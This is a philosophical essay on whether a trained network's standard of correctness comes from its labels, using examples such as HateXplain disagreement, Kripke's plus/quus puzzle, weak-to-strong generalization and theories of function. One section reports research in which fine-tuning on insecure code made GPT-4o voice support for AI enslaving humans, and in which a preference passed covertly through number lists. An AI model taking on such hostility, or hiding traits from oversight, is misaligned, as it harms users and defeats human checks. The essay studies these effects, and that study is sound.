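"Averaging" can mean several things in training, and they don't all lose the same information. Suppose three people label the same online post, and two call it hate speech while the third calls it merely offensive. If the engineers keep all three labels, and the network gives probability p to "hate speech" and 1 − p to "offensive", its average loss on the post is

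L = −(2/3) ln p − (1/3) ln(1 − p).

This loss is lowest when p = 2/3, so the network does best by reproducing the split. If the engineers first reduce the labels to a majority vote, the loss becomes L = −ln p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1. The third person's opinion is lost, and training pushes the network toward certainty about a case on which people disagreed. Even a network that has learned the split won't show it if it outputs only the most likely label.

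Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for these effects in HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The labellers disagreed on 48.7 percent of the training posts. In 42.6 percent of the disputed test posts, all three saw some harm and differed only over whether it amounted to hate speech. The labellers had also highlighted the words that led them to their answers. When two of them chose different labels for one of these posts, their highlighted words overlapped substantially 73 percent of the time, and some pairs had marked exactly the same words. This fits better with people noticing the same things and drawing the line in different places than with careless reading, though with only three labellers per post the researchers can't rule out error in any given case.

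They then trained one network on majority labels and a second on the proportions. A third had a separate output for each of 106 labellers, and they averaged those outputs. All three networks got at least 80 percent of undisputed posts right, but 58, 58 and 55 percent of disputed ones. They differed more in their average confidence when they got a borderline post wrong, which was 0.71 for the first, 0.65 for the second and 0.50 for the third.

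Muhumuza and colleagues conclude from the low accuracy that no training method can repair the damage, and that engineers must change how they collect labels. The low accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it looks. On a post with a 2–1 split, a labeller picked at random would match the majority only two times in three, so much of the drop may come from scoring the networks against a single answer where people gave two. The results on confidence don't have this problem. They are what we would expect from the formula, since a vote removes the information a network would need to be unsure.

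In human feedback training, if two of three annotators prefer one answer to another and the engineers keep all the comparisons, the reward model's loss is lowest when its scores for the two answers differ by ln 2, about 0.69. The gap reflects how lopsided the preference was, but not who held it. Training the language model to earn high scores then favours the higher-scoring answer, however narrow its lead. As *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out, combined labels from several raters reward a model equally for a decisive answer whether or not the raters agreed. When judges disagree in court, the majority decides the case, but the dissenting opinions go on record for later courts to consult.

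Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, measured how the handling of disagreement among raters affects language models. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Ratings of the same answer varied in 85.3 percent of cases, although even a 4 against a 5 on the five-point scale counts as variation. Some of the differences were between groups, with men rating the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. The researchers then trained models on the toxicity ratings in several ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than taking a majority vote. Part of that advantage may come from having more data, because giving each answer a single label reduces 5,475 ratings to at most 1,761. Still, both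 versions started from the same people's opinions, and the models differed because of how the researchers combined the ratings.

Some critics consider majority voting unfair as well as wasteful. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, calls it a primary site of demographic discrimination, because a group that is small among the labellers will usually be outvoted. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that several answers to a prompt may be acceptable, and that pooling the ratings can reduce them to one. Both criticisms assume that raters hold opinions about what they rate. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), some ratings may instead reflect no attitude at all, an attitude the rater made up on the spot, or a quirk of how researchers asked the question. Raters have to choose an answer even when they have no view. If that explains a disagreement, a majority vote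 suppresses nobody's values, and keeping all the ratings preserves noise.

A vote can even produce a standard that nobody holds. If three labellers judge three posts and each is in the minority on a different post, the majority labels won't match any labeller's full set of answers. A network that reproduces those labels perfectly will disagree with each of its supervisors on one post. Its standard depends on people throughout, as premise 3 requires, but one can't say which of them it was borrowed from, since part of it comes from the voting rule.

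### Labels that no one wrote as labels

In next-word prediction, the labels are words from texts that people wrote. These writers chose each word but had little to do with its use in training. Engineers choose which of their texts to include.

Texts written for other purposes can still carry moral standards. GPT-3 was not trained on a dataset made to teach morality, but its score on the Delphi test rose from 60.2 to 82.8 percent when Jiang and colleagues put a few solved examples in its prompt, which does not change the model's weights. Presumably the model had already learned much of what it needed from ordinary writing, and the examples indicated which kind of answer the researchers wanted. Anthropic relies on a similar assumption. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how it wants its Claude models to behave, explains that they draw on human concepts by default because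 of the role of human text in their training.

Labels can also come from events. If engineers train a network to forecast rain, whether today's output is right depends on tomorrow's weather. The engineers chose to ask about rain and set how many millimetres count, but they have no control over whether it rains. The forager's mistaken belief about a species could never have entered such a dataset, because the labels don't depend on anyone's opinion.

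Most outcomes used as labels depend partly on human judgement. COMPAS, a system that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, learned from records of who was arrested again. Balagopalan and colleagues call rearrest a biased proxy for reoffending. An arrest requires a police officer to be present and decide to make it, so two people who commit the same offence may get different labels if police patrol one person's street more often. The label therefore reflects police decisions as well as the defendant's behaviour, even though the police didn't know their decisions would help train a system.

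When answers can be checked mechanically, engineers can have a program mark them, for example by comparing a calculation with a known solution or running code against a set of tests. The answer to 17 × 24 is 408, whatever a supervisor believes. The marking of code depends more on which tests people write. If the tests for a sorting program include no list with a repeated number, a program that deletes repeats but is otherwise correct will pass. The people who wrote the tests are responsible for that gap, even though none of them approved the faulty program.

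Premise 3 is still true of the rain forecaster and the calculator, since neither weather nor arithmetic is part of the network. But "borrowed" fits these cases badly, because people chose the question and the method of checking but did not determine which answers were right.

### Ratings by a model with a written standard

People seem least directly involved in individual judgments when one model rates another's outputs against a written text. Anthropic reports in *Claude's new constitution* that it has trained Claude models with Constitutional AI since 2023 and now uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude itself generates much of the training material: conversations to which the constitution is relevant, responses that accord with it, and rankings of possible responses. A ranking can serve the same purpose in training as an annotator's choice between two answers, but it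 comes from a model applying a principle that a person wrote.

How much this leaves to the model depends on the text. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the new version moves from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, while keeping a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. A flat prohibition settles most of the cases it covers, but applying a principle about avoiding harm requires deciding what counts as harm in a particular conversation. If Claude produces the ranking, its decision becomes the label unless a person steps in. Balagopalan and colleagues' results suggest checking whether a model that applies a written rule gives borderline cases the benefit of the doubt, as their human judges did.

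Using a written text also changes who sets the standard. Ali and colleagues complain that methods such as Constitutional AI bypass human disagreement by fixing the principles in advance. A company's writers choose those principles among themselves, and they are a far smaller group than a crowd of annotators. But outsiders can read a written standard. Talat and colleagues objected that nobody could contest the norms inside Delphi because no one had stated them. Anthropic has published its constitution, so critics can quote the sentence they reject, though they can't learn from it how a model ranked any particular pair of answers.

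The constitution (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also lists "several Claude models" as authors alongside humans. If "the system" means the network now in training, premise 3 holds, because earlier models are outside it, just as a human annotator is. If it means Claude as a series of models, the premise is only partly true, because some of the standard came from inside. A defender of the argument can correctly answer that the earlier models learned from human writing and human ratings, so the standard still came from people in the end. But so many writers, raters and earlier models contributed that calling any one of them the lender of the standard would be arbitrary. It is much easier to identify who has authority over the standard, because Anthropic decides what the constitution says and which models it applies to, and has already exempted some of its specialised models.

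## Whether examples and labels fix a standard

According to Premise 2, the chosen inputs and labels fix the standard for which of a system's outputs are correct. This is plausible for the forager's 1,000 photographs, but a new photograph has no label, so the premise holds only if the 1,000 pairs also determine the correct output for photographs outside the set. A philosophical puzzle about addition raises the same difficulty.

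### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke set out the puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply it to language models. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "+" she has always meant a different function, quus:

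x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum she has done fits quus as well as plus, so her record doesn't show that 125 is the right answer rather than 5. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what makes it true that she meant plus. She may reply that she learned to add by counting two heaps together, but her past counting also fits a deviant rule that gives 5 for large heaps. Any further rule she cites has the same problem, because she has applied it only a finite number of times.

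A natural reply is that she was disposed to answer 125 all along, even before anyone asked. Barman and colleagues consider this reply on behalf of language models, which assign probabilities to continuations that have never come up. They answer that the sceptic can ask how she knows that her disposition is to add rather than to "quadd". Kripke also objected that dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If meaning were only a matter of dispositions, someone who regularly forgets to carry would be computing a different function perfectly instead of adding badly. His main objection was that what she means by "+" is supposed to determine what she should answer, whereas a disposition determines only what she will answer.

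A network's dispositions are unusually easy to discover, since anyone who has the weights can enter 68 + 57 and read the output. If it is 5, the network may be a bad adder or a perfect quadder, and inspecting the weights won't settle which. Kripke concluded that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on what its designer intended. This puts the standard in the designer's intention, not in the labels, so it helps the argument that standards are borrowed less than it seems to. The sceptic can also ask what made the designer's intention one about plus. Kripke's own solution appeals to the way a community corrects its members, which a later section discusses.

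### Many functions fit one training set

Learning theory has a counterpart to the puzzle. Suppose a mushroom guide records whether the cap is red, whether the gills are white and whether the stem has a ring. These three yes-or-no features allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of mushroom. If the forager has labelled five of them, there are 2³ = 8 ways to label the other three, all consistent with his five labels. Each unlabelled kind is "edible" in four of these ways and "poisonous" in the other four.

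The same is true of networks on a larger scale. Freiesleben (2023) explains in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that networks often have more weights than training examples, so infinitely many settings of the weights can match the training data perfectly while doing badly on other data. Yet training ends with one setting. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some functions over others that fit equally well, and this includes the network's architecture, meaning how its parts connect.

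The single-weight system from the second section shows how the architecture can decide. Its training inputs were 1 and 2, with the labels 1 and 2. The function "output the input" fits, but so does

x + k(x − 1)(x − 2)

for every value of k, because the extra term vanishes at both training inputs. For the input 3, this function gives 3 + 2k, which can be any number at all. A system that can only multiply its input by one weight can't represent any of these functions except the one with k = 0, so it outputs 3.

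When several solutions fit the training examples, the starting weights can also determine which one a system learns. Suppose a system outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, in which both inputs are 1 and the label is 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 will fit. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them stays the same. Weights that start at 0 and 0 end at 1 and 1, while weights that start at 1 and 0 end at 1.5 and 0.5. On a new input where x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the first system outputs 1 and the second outputs 1.5. In a real network the starting weights are random, so nobody chooses their effect on the outcome.

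No learning method can avoid having a bias. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* (2025) discusses the "no-free-lunch" theorems, which show that for any learning method there are possible situations in which it will probably do badly. A better-known version states that all methods do equally well on average over every possible situation. Sterkenburg objects that this average gives equal weight to all situations, which amounts to assuming that the world is random and there is nothing to learn. The same objection applies to the mushroom example if one takes the four-to-four split to mean that an unlabelled kind has a 50 percent chance of being edible. The split shows only that the labels don't determine whether that kind is edible.

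The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues from this gap that learning algorithms can't be free of values, because engineers must add assumptions and will choose them partly on social or political grounds. Sterkenburg objects that an engineer may adopt an assumption because she believes it is true of the subject, just as a chemist who has tested one sample of a salt expects other samples to form the same kind of crystal. But he agrees that practical considerations also affect the choice. In an early network for reading handwritten digits, the engineers measured error by squared differences partly because gradient descent can't work with a plain count of mistakes. On both views, people contribute a good deal to a network's answers besides the labels.

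A defender of premise 2 might therefore revise it to include the architecture, the learning method and the starting weights. Together with the examples, these determine an output for every possible input. But if they also determined which output was correct, any answer the trained network gave about a new photograph would be right by definition, like the answers of the woman who forgets to carry. The inductive bias explains why the network gives the answer it does, but it can't make that answer correct.

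### What learning theory assumes

Learning theorists do have a standard for new inputs. They suppose that examples come from an unknown distribution D, which gives the probability of each combination of input and label, and define the true risk of a classifier f as

R(f) = P(f(x) ≠ y), for an example (x, y) drawn from D.

The true risk of a classifier f is the probability that f misclassifies a new example drawn from a distribution D. Sterkenburg describes the central result for this setting. If the range of available classifiers is limited enough and there are enough training examples, the classifier with the fewest training errors will, with high probability, have a true risk close to the lowest in that range. This holds for any D, provided that training and test examples are drawn independently from it.

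The theorem explains why matching old labels can be a good way to match new ones. But it applies to whatever D is given, and the labels in D may be the ones the forager would type. In that case, a network has a low true risk when it agrees with him about new photographs, including those of the species he gets wrong. The word "true" only distinguishes the risk over D from the error rate on the training set.

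D can also leave cases open. Freiesleben points out that the best possible predictor is determined only for inputs that have some probability of occurring. If the numbers in D are always below 57, plus and quus both have a true risk of zero, and even infinitely many labelled sums from D would not distinguish them.

Barman and colleagues are right to distinguish two problems. David Hume's problem of induction is what reason we have to expect new cases to resemble old ones. Someone who assumes that old and new cases come from the same distribution D has set that problem aside. Kripke's problem is what makes one way of continuing correct, and it arises even for someone who can predict perfectly how everyone will continue.

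### Testing a model for a rule

Barman and colleagues conclude that a good score on a finite test can't show that a model has acquired a rule, because the test only adds more cases to the record. They propose measuring how performance changes as the test cases move steadily further from those in training. Addition suits this because the rule stays the same for longer numbers. They trained several models on 50,000 sums each and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. The percentages below are the share of answers that were completely correct.

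| Model and longest number in training | Within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B with help in aligning digits, 20 digits | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |

The last two rows bear directly on premise 2. The researchers gave one version of the Qwen model extra information about which column each digit belongs to, but no procedure for carrying. Both versions were trained on sums labelled with correct answers, but they extended those labels very differently because their inductive biases differed.

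In another test, Barman and colleagues stated a rule for adding digit by digit and asked models to show every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those 90 had every step right too. It got 39 percent of 35-digit sums right. The researchers also used 214 pairs of word problems with different stories and numbers but the same calculation. A model had to write a formula for one problem and apply it to the other. Qwen3-32B scored 91.6 percent and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 90.2 percent when they solved the second problem directly, but they scored 86.9 and 72.0 percent when they had to use their own formulas. With more extreme numbers, the larger model's formulas were as good as before, but it applied only 90 of its 191 correct formulas successfully, compared with 181 originally.

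These results are good evidence that a model can answer correctly without using the stated rule. They are weaker evidence about which rule, if any, it has learned, because a person who understands addition will also make mistakes when adding 35-digit numbers in her head. Barman and colleagues reply that someone who knows the rule should get gradually worse, rather than failing suddenly one digit past the training range. But they acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate difficulty applying the rule from difficulty representing long numbers, and that tools might let a model handle more digits. A model that can run a short program could do these sums easily.

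A perfect score would not answer the sceptic either, since a model that adds correctly up to 35 digits may follow a rule that departs from addition at 36. The model's errors count as errors only because the researchers hold it to addition. The labels for sums of up to 15 digits fit both "add" and "add up to 15 digits, then output anything". Barman and colleagues chose arithmetic because they could specify the correct extension independently of the training examples, which is harder to do for "hate speech" or "threatening behaviour".

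### Labels as fallible evidence

Labels might be evidence of the standard even if they don't constitute it. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski develops this idea in *Learning Normativity* (2020). His main example is language. Children hear plenty of mistakes and mostly learn not to repeat them. A large collection of English texts, a grammar book's rules and native speakers' judgements are all good evidence of correct usage, but Demski thinks each is sometimes wrong and none defines it. Nearly everyone learns the language anyway. He would like machines to learn norms the same way, from feedback that may be wrong at any point.

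Ordinary training on a single label pushes the probability of that label towards 1. Demski suggests letting people indicate how strong a piece of evidence is, so that later evidence can outweigh it. Suppose a learner starts with a 50 percent probability that a species is edible, and treats the forager's label as favouring "edible" by 9 to 1. The probability of "edible" rises to 90 percent. If three independent reports of illness then each favour "poisonous" by 3 to 1, the odds of "edible" become 9 to 27, and its probability falls to 25 percent.

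The learner should also be able to revise how it interprets past labels. In Demski's example, it might discover that someone gives poorer feedback just before lunch. It might also learn that by "weird" people sometimes mean "unusual" and sometimes "bad". But engineers would have to specify how the learner should interpret feedback, and they could get this wrong as well. They could have it learn how to interpret feedback, but then they would have to specify how it should learn that. At every level, people have useful information but no loss function they would trust completely.

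Demski's answer is to have one learner work on all the levels at once and apply what it learns at one level to the others. People would give it feedback on its reasoning as well as its answers, and no part of the system would be exempt. He first described a system built from "quantilizers". To guard against errors in the ratings, these pick at random from the best-rated options instead of always taking the top one. He soon began to suspect that quantilizers weren't the right starting point, as he wrote in *Recursive Quantilizers II*.

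In a review with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, Jérémy doubts that language has a single correct usage for a learner to approach. Journalists and novelists follow different norms, and people who lay down rules for everyone often have a social or political aim. The reviewers also think the regress remains. For instance, if the learner prefers simple explanations at every level, it is unclear what would provide feedback on how it applies that preference. They regard this as an open problem for Demski's programme, not a refutation of it.

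Demski's proposal still casts doubt on premise 2, since it describes a coherent kind of learning in which a label can be wrong by the standard the learner is trying to learn. It doesn't solve Kripke's problem, because labels can be evidence only if there is something for them to be evidence of. The forager's label can be evidence of whether a species is poisonous, since mushrooms affect people whether or not anyone labels them. For correct English, Demski says what the standard isn't but not what makes one usage correct, so the sceptic could accept his whole account of learning and still ask that question.

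### Networks that do better than their labels

Demski notes that people often recognise good work more easily than they produce it, so they could tell if a system trained to imitate human writing had begun to write better than humans. In simpler settings, researchers have trained networks that give better answers than the ones in their training data.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They kept one correct label for each image and added up to 100 copies of the image with labels drawn at random. A random label is right one time in ten, so with 100 copies, an average of about 11 of each image's 101 labels were correct. Their best network still named 91 percent of digits correctly on a test set with clean labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a network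 reached 85 percent after training with 10 randomly labeled copies of each image alongside the correctly labeled one.

This is possible because a network lowers its average cross-entropy loss by reproducing the proportions of the labels, as with the disputed posts in the previous section. On average, the true digit accounts for 11/101 of an image's labels here, about 10.9 percent, and each other digit for 10/101, about 9.9 percent. If a network learns these average proportions and outputs the most probable digit, it will classify every image in the clean test set correctly, even though it disagrees with about 89 percent of its training labels.

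Across all the images of a given digit, the correct label was still the most common one, so a network could find it by pooling the labels of similar images, even where chance had given a single image more copies of a wrong label. The result therefore doesn't show that networks can find the truth independently of their labels. Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that favoured particular wrong digits, with 20 noisy labels for every correct one. Performance held up until the most common wrong label was about as common as the correct one. The noise also never depended on the particular image, whereas real labellers make more mistakes on badly written digits. Training on more labels like the forager's would not have helped, because he called the poisonous species "edible" all 30 times.

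In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied systematic errors of this kind. They wanted to know whether people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model in place of the people. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the design. Researchers first train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples, mistakes included. They train a large model on those labels and compare it with an identical large model trained on correct ones. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

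PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor),

where the student is the large model trained on the weak labels and the ceiling is the one trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 80 percent and the ceiling 90 percent, the PGR is 20/30, or about 67 percent. In that case the student must disagree with its supervisor on at least 20 percent of the examples. A student that copied every label would have a PGR of zero.

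Burns and colleagues found that strong students usually outperformed their supervisors. Across 22 language tasks, they tested an extra loss term that encouraged the student to be confident in its own predictions, even where they differed from the weak labels. With this term, GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 when its supervisor was only at GPT-2's level, though still worse than it could with correct labels. The researchers treated the student's tendency to imitate its supervisor's mistakes as a problem to be understood.

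Some of the student's advantage comes from what it already knows. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60 percent accuracy could learn from a teacher with 70 percent and reach 75. It attributes the gain to complementary knowledge, where each model is right about some things that the other gets wrong. A large language model gets most of this knowledge from next-word prediction, so the student may do better than the weak labels partly because it has learned from many others. A defender of the argument can reply that the student is still borrowing from people, though from more of them.

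Mathematical work from 2026 suggests that earlier knowledge isn't the whole explanation. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analyse simple two-layer networks without pretraining, in which a wider student learns from a narrower teacher. Under certain assumptions, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's. If the constant were 1, a teacher with an error of 0.1 would produce a student with an error of 0.01. They also identify conditions in which the student gains less or nothing. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show for a related kind of network that the student can improve with more data at the best possible rate even if its teacher doesn't improve.

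The extra accuracy in these cases must come from the student's inductive bias. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations: the student may be able to represent more functions than the teacher, engineers may penalise complicated solutions more heavily, or they may stop training before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors. It then considers a student that has none of these advantages but can't copy its teacher exactly, because it sees only a limited number of the teacher's answers. This limit can help if it makes the teacher's errors harder to copy than the pattern behind its correct answers. Whether it does depends on the target, which the theorists choose themselves in the proofs.

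*Trust Functions* (2026) takes a more direct approach, training an additional network to estimate which of the weak teacher's labels are correct. This network learns from a separate set of examples with known answers, and the student then trains only on the labels that the network rates most highly. The standard that the student is supposed to reach therefore still enters its training, but only through the selection of labels.

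### Insecure code and a fondness for owls

Networks can also go beyond their training labels in harmful ways. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 percent of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

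The most informative control kept the same insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. Training on these pairs did not produce the broad change in behaviour. Since the labels were the same in both experiments, they can't have suggested a standard on their own. The requests mattered too, because giving someone insecure code helps a teacher who asked for it but betrays a user who doesn't know it is insecure.

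All 6,000 original pairs fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code when asked for code", and a wide one, "act against the people you are talking to". The two rules call for different replies to someone who is bored. The model's behaviour fell between them, since most of its answers to the selected questions remained harmless. The standard that made the hostile answers wrong came from the researchers' instructions to another copy of GPT-4o, which rated the answers, and not from any label in the new training set.

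In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a plain list in the required format, and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Lists from a model without the instruction had no comparable effect. The preference also generally didn't pass between models with different starting weights, which is strong evidence that the numbers didn't contain a message that any capable model could decode.

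A simplified case shows how unrelated examples can pass on a trait. Suppose that a model's output is just a weighted sum of its inputs, and that the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ. On an input x, their outputs differ by Δ·x, which is the sum of each weight's change multiplied by the corresponding input. One step of gradient descent towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

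η (Δ·x) x.

We can check whether this step moves the student in the direction of Δ by multiplying it by Δ in the same way. The result is η(Δ·x)², which is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any input moves the student towards the teacher's change, or at worst not away from it. Cloud and colleagues prove a similar result for networks in general, if the teacher and student start from the same weights and the changes are small.

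In the terms of the second section, the student copied its teacher's preference without becoming answerable to it. The labels made some continuations of a number list right and others wrong, but none covered favourite animals, so naming the owl was not a mistake and naming the dolphin would not have been either. People can therefore pass on a trait to a system without using any example that sets a standard for it. This counts against premise 2 from the other side, since training can shape behaviour well beyond what the labels make correct or incorrect.

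### Who supplies the second standard

Judging whether a network does better than its labels requires a standard other than those labels. Rolnick and colleagues used the original labels of the datasets they had corrupted, and Burns and colleagues used correct labels that they kept from the student. Because people had prepared the better answers in advance in both cases, neither result shows how to recognise an improvement when no one has the better answers, as might happen with a system more capable than its supervisors.

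A defender of the argument may accept this and reply that the researchers fix the standard instead, and they are outside the system too. The argument would then need a different second premise, that the standard is whatever people choose to judge the system by. That premise is no longer about training, so it would apply equally to a hand-written program or a bridge. It would also allow one network to have a different standard for each person who judges it.

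It also confuses choosing a standard with deciding what meets it. If every expert agreed with the forager, the labels in a test of the mushroom network would match his and the network would score perfectly, but people who ate the mushroom would still become ill.

Distinguishing what a system does, what engineers trained it to do and what it ought to do removes much of the confusion. A network might learn from textbooks about fungi as well as from the forager's photographs, and then output "poisonous" when given a new photograph of the poisonous species. Anyone can observe that it does this, but it is less clear what the engineers trained it to do. They lowered its loss on 30 photographs labelled "edible", which is a reason to think they trained it to output "edible" here too. But functions that output "poisonous" here can also fit those 30 examples, and the textbooks were part of its training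 too.

What the network ought to output depends on whether people want a guide to safe eating or a model of the forager's habits (see the second section). If they want a guide, the network has done better than its labels. If they want a model of his habits, it has made an error, and engineers might reasonably retrain it until it calls the mushroom edible. The labels alone don't determine which description is right, but the reason training preserved some of the network's dispositions and not others might.

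## Standards that arise from a history of training

A heart that can't pump blood is defective, even though nobody decided what hearts are for. Many philosophers explain this by the history of hearts. If training gives a network a similar history, the network could have a standard of its own, rather than one that belongs to someone else, even though that standard came from outside the network.

### Functions from selection

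A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, so hearts that pump became common, but the noise made no such difference. According to the selected-effects theory of function, a part's function is whatever activity explains why selection kept parts of that kind, so the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function because it descends from hearts that did, so it is malfunctioning. In 1984, Ruth Millikan based a theory of meaning on functions of this kind.

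Butlin contrasts hearts with glaciers, which also affect their surroundings but can't do so correctly or incorrectly. He uses "norm" for any non-arbitrary standard of correctness, or of better and worse performance, which earlier sections simply called a standard. Such norms needn't create obligations, since a part may have a function that nobody ought to use it for, as in Papineau's remark about knuckles.

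The standard for whether a heart is working properly depends on facts outside that heart: what other hearts did in animals that died long ago. Those facts don't just explain where the standard came from. They also constitute it, because a similar piece of muscle with a different past might have a different function or none. But nobody gave the heart this standard, and nobody has the authority to revise it. If premise 4 were true, pumping wouldn't be the heart's own function, and it is hard to see whose function it would be instead.

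The theory needs some limit on which histories count. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing has a function if it exists because of its effects. Christopher Boorse replied with the counterexample of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak exists because of its effects, yet poisoning people is not its function. Someone who wants to extend functions from evolution to learning therefore has to show that learning is more like the evolution of the heart than the persistence of the leak.

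### Learning that gives an internal state a job

Fred Dretske argued in the 1980s that learning within a single life can give an internal state something to be right or wrong about. As Butlin presents the account, it has three conditions:

- Internal states of some type R go together with a feature E of the environment.
- The system learns to produce outputs of type B when it is in an R-state.
- It learns this partly because R-states go together with E.

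Butlin's example is a bird whose visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. At first the state isn't specially connected with pecking. The bird pecks at various things, finds the red pellets good to eat, and gradually comes to peck whenever it is in that state. It learns to do this because the state occurs when red pellets are present; if the state had occurred with gravel instead, pecking would have brought no reward. In Dretske's view, the state from then on represents red pellets, and he was willing to say that the bird "thinks" they are there. If the bird later pecks at a red bead, it makes an error by a standard that comes from its own past.

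Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. One answer is that plants and simple devices would otherwise qualify. The scarlet gilia's flowers change colour at the height of summer, so the plant must have an internal state that tracks the season and triggers the change. A thermostat has a state that tracks low temperatures and turns on the heating. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying by itself. He grants Dretske the learning requirement for the sake of argument, but suggests adding that agents need some independence from what their designers knew. This addition separates the thermostat from the mushroom network, because the thermostat's makers chose the link between temperature and heating, but no engineer chose which patterns of activity inside the network would lead to "edible".

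Dretske argued in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing can be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising because Dretske had discussed learning in neural networks a few years earlier. A neural network seems to be both, since engineers build it and training on examples then shapes it.

### Feedback as a source of functions

Nicholas Shea extended the idea in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes the three processes that Shea thinks can "stabilise" a disposition, meaning explain why it persists: natural selection, contribution to an individual organism's survival, and learning from feedback. An outcome of behaviour counts as successful if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the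 disposition behind it. Shea includes these processes because they produce, in nature, complex systems that can bring about the same result in varied circumstances, rather than offering a general definition of function that a gas leak might satisfy.

Butlin applies this to machines by setting out what natural selection and learning have in common.

| Element | Natural selection | Training a network |
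|---|---|---|
| What changes | A population | The network |
| Features that persist or disappear | Traits of organisms | Combinations of weights and the dispositions they produce |
| Input | The environment that a new generation faces | A photograph |
| Output | The effects of the traits | Probabilities for "edible" and "poisonous" |
| Feedback | The number of offspring | The label and the loss |

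The analogy between gradient descent and evolution isn't perfect. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves each weight in the direction of lower loss. They don't think this difference matters, because both processes distinguish normal from abnormal pursuit of a result. On their account, the function of a configuration of weights is its role in minimising the loss.

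A more serious difference is that selected-effects theorists explain a feature by what earlier instances of it did, whereas gradient descent calculates a new weight before the network has used it. But once a disposition reliably produces the training label, training leaves it almost unchanged because it produces that label. When the label is "edible", for example, the correction is proportional to 0.9 if the network gives that answer a probability of 0.1, but only to 0.01 if the probability is 0.99. This is close enough to the history of the heart to support saying that such dispositions have functions.

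On this view, the forager's network keeps its function after everyone who labelled the photographs has died. A new owner could give it another function by retraining it, but could not change why the earlier training preserved its dispositions.

Butlin takes the designers' role in making a network as further support for the view that its history of training gives it a function, since a learning method itself has a function, which it gets from evolution or from whoever designed it. But the function a network gets from its history can conflict with the one its designers intended. Suppose an engineer accidentally swaps the columns "edible" and "poisonous" and trains a network until it calls every poisonous species edible. He built it to warn people, so it fails by his design, but it succeeds by its history because its dispositions persisted as a result of producing the swapped labels. The history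 therefore adds something to the engineer's intention, contrary to the objection that an artefact gets its function only from its designers, even if nobody would want the network to perform the function its history gives it.

### Functions and goals

The image classifier AlexNet satisfies the conditions that Dretske uses to define action. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with images of pandas, and the network learns to give "panda" a high probability when that pattern occurs. It learns this partly because of the correlation, since training tends to preserve weights that lead from the pattern to the right label. Dretske's theory therefore implies that AlexNet acts. Butlin regards this as a reason to revise the theory, because AlexNet performs a function, as a heart does, but pursues no goal.

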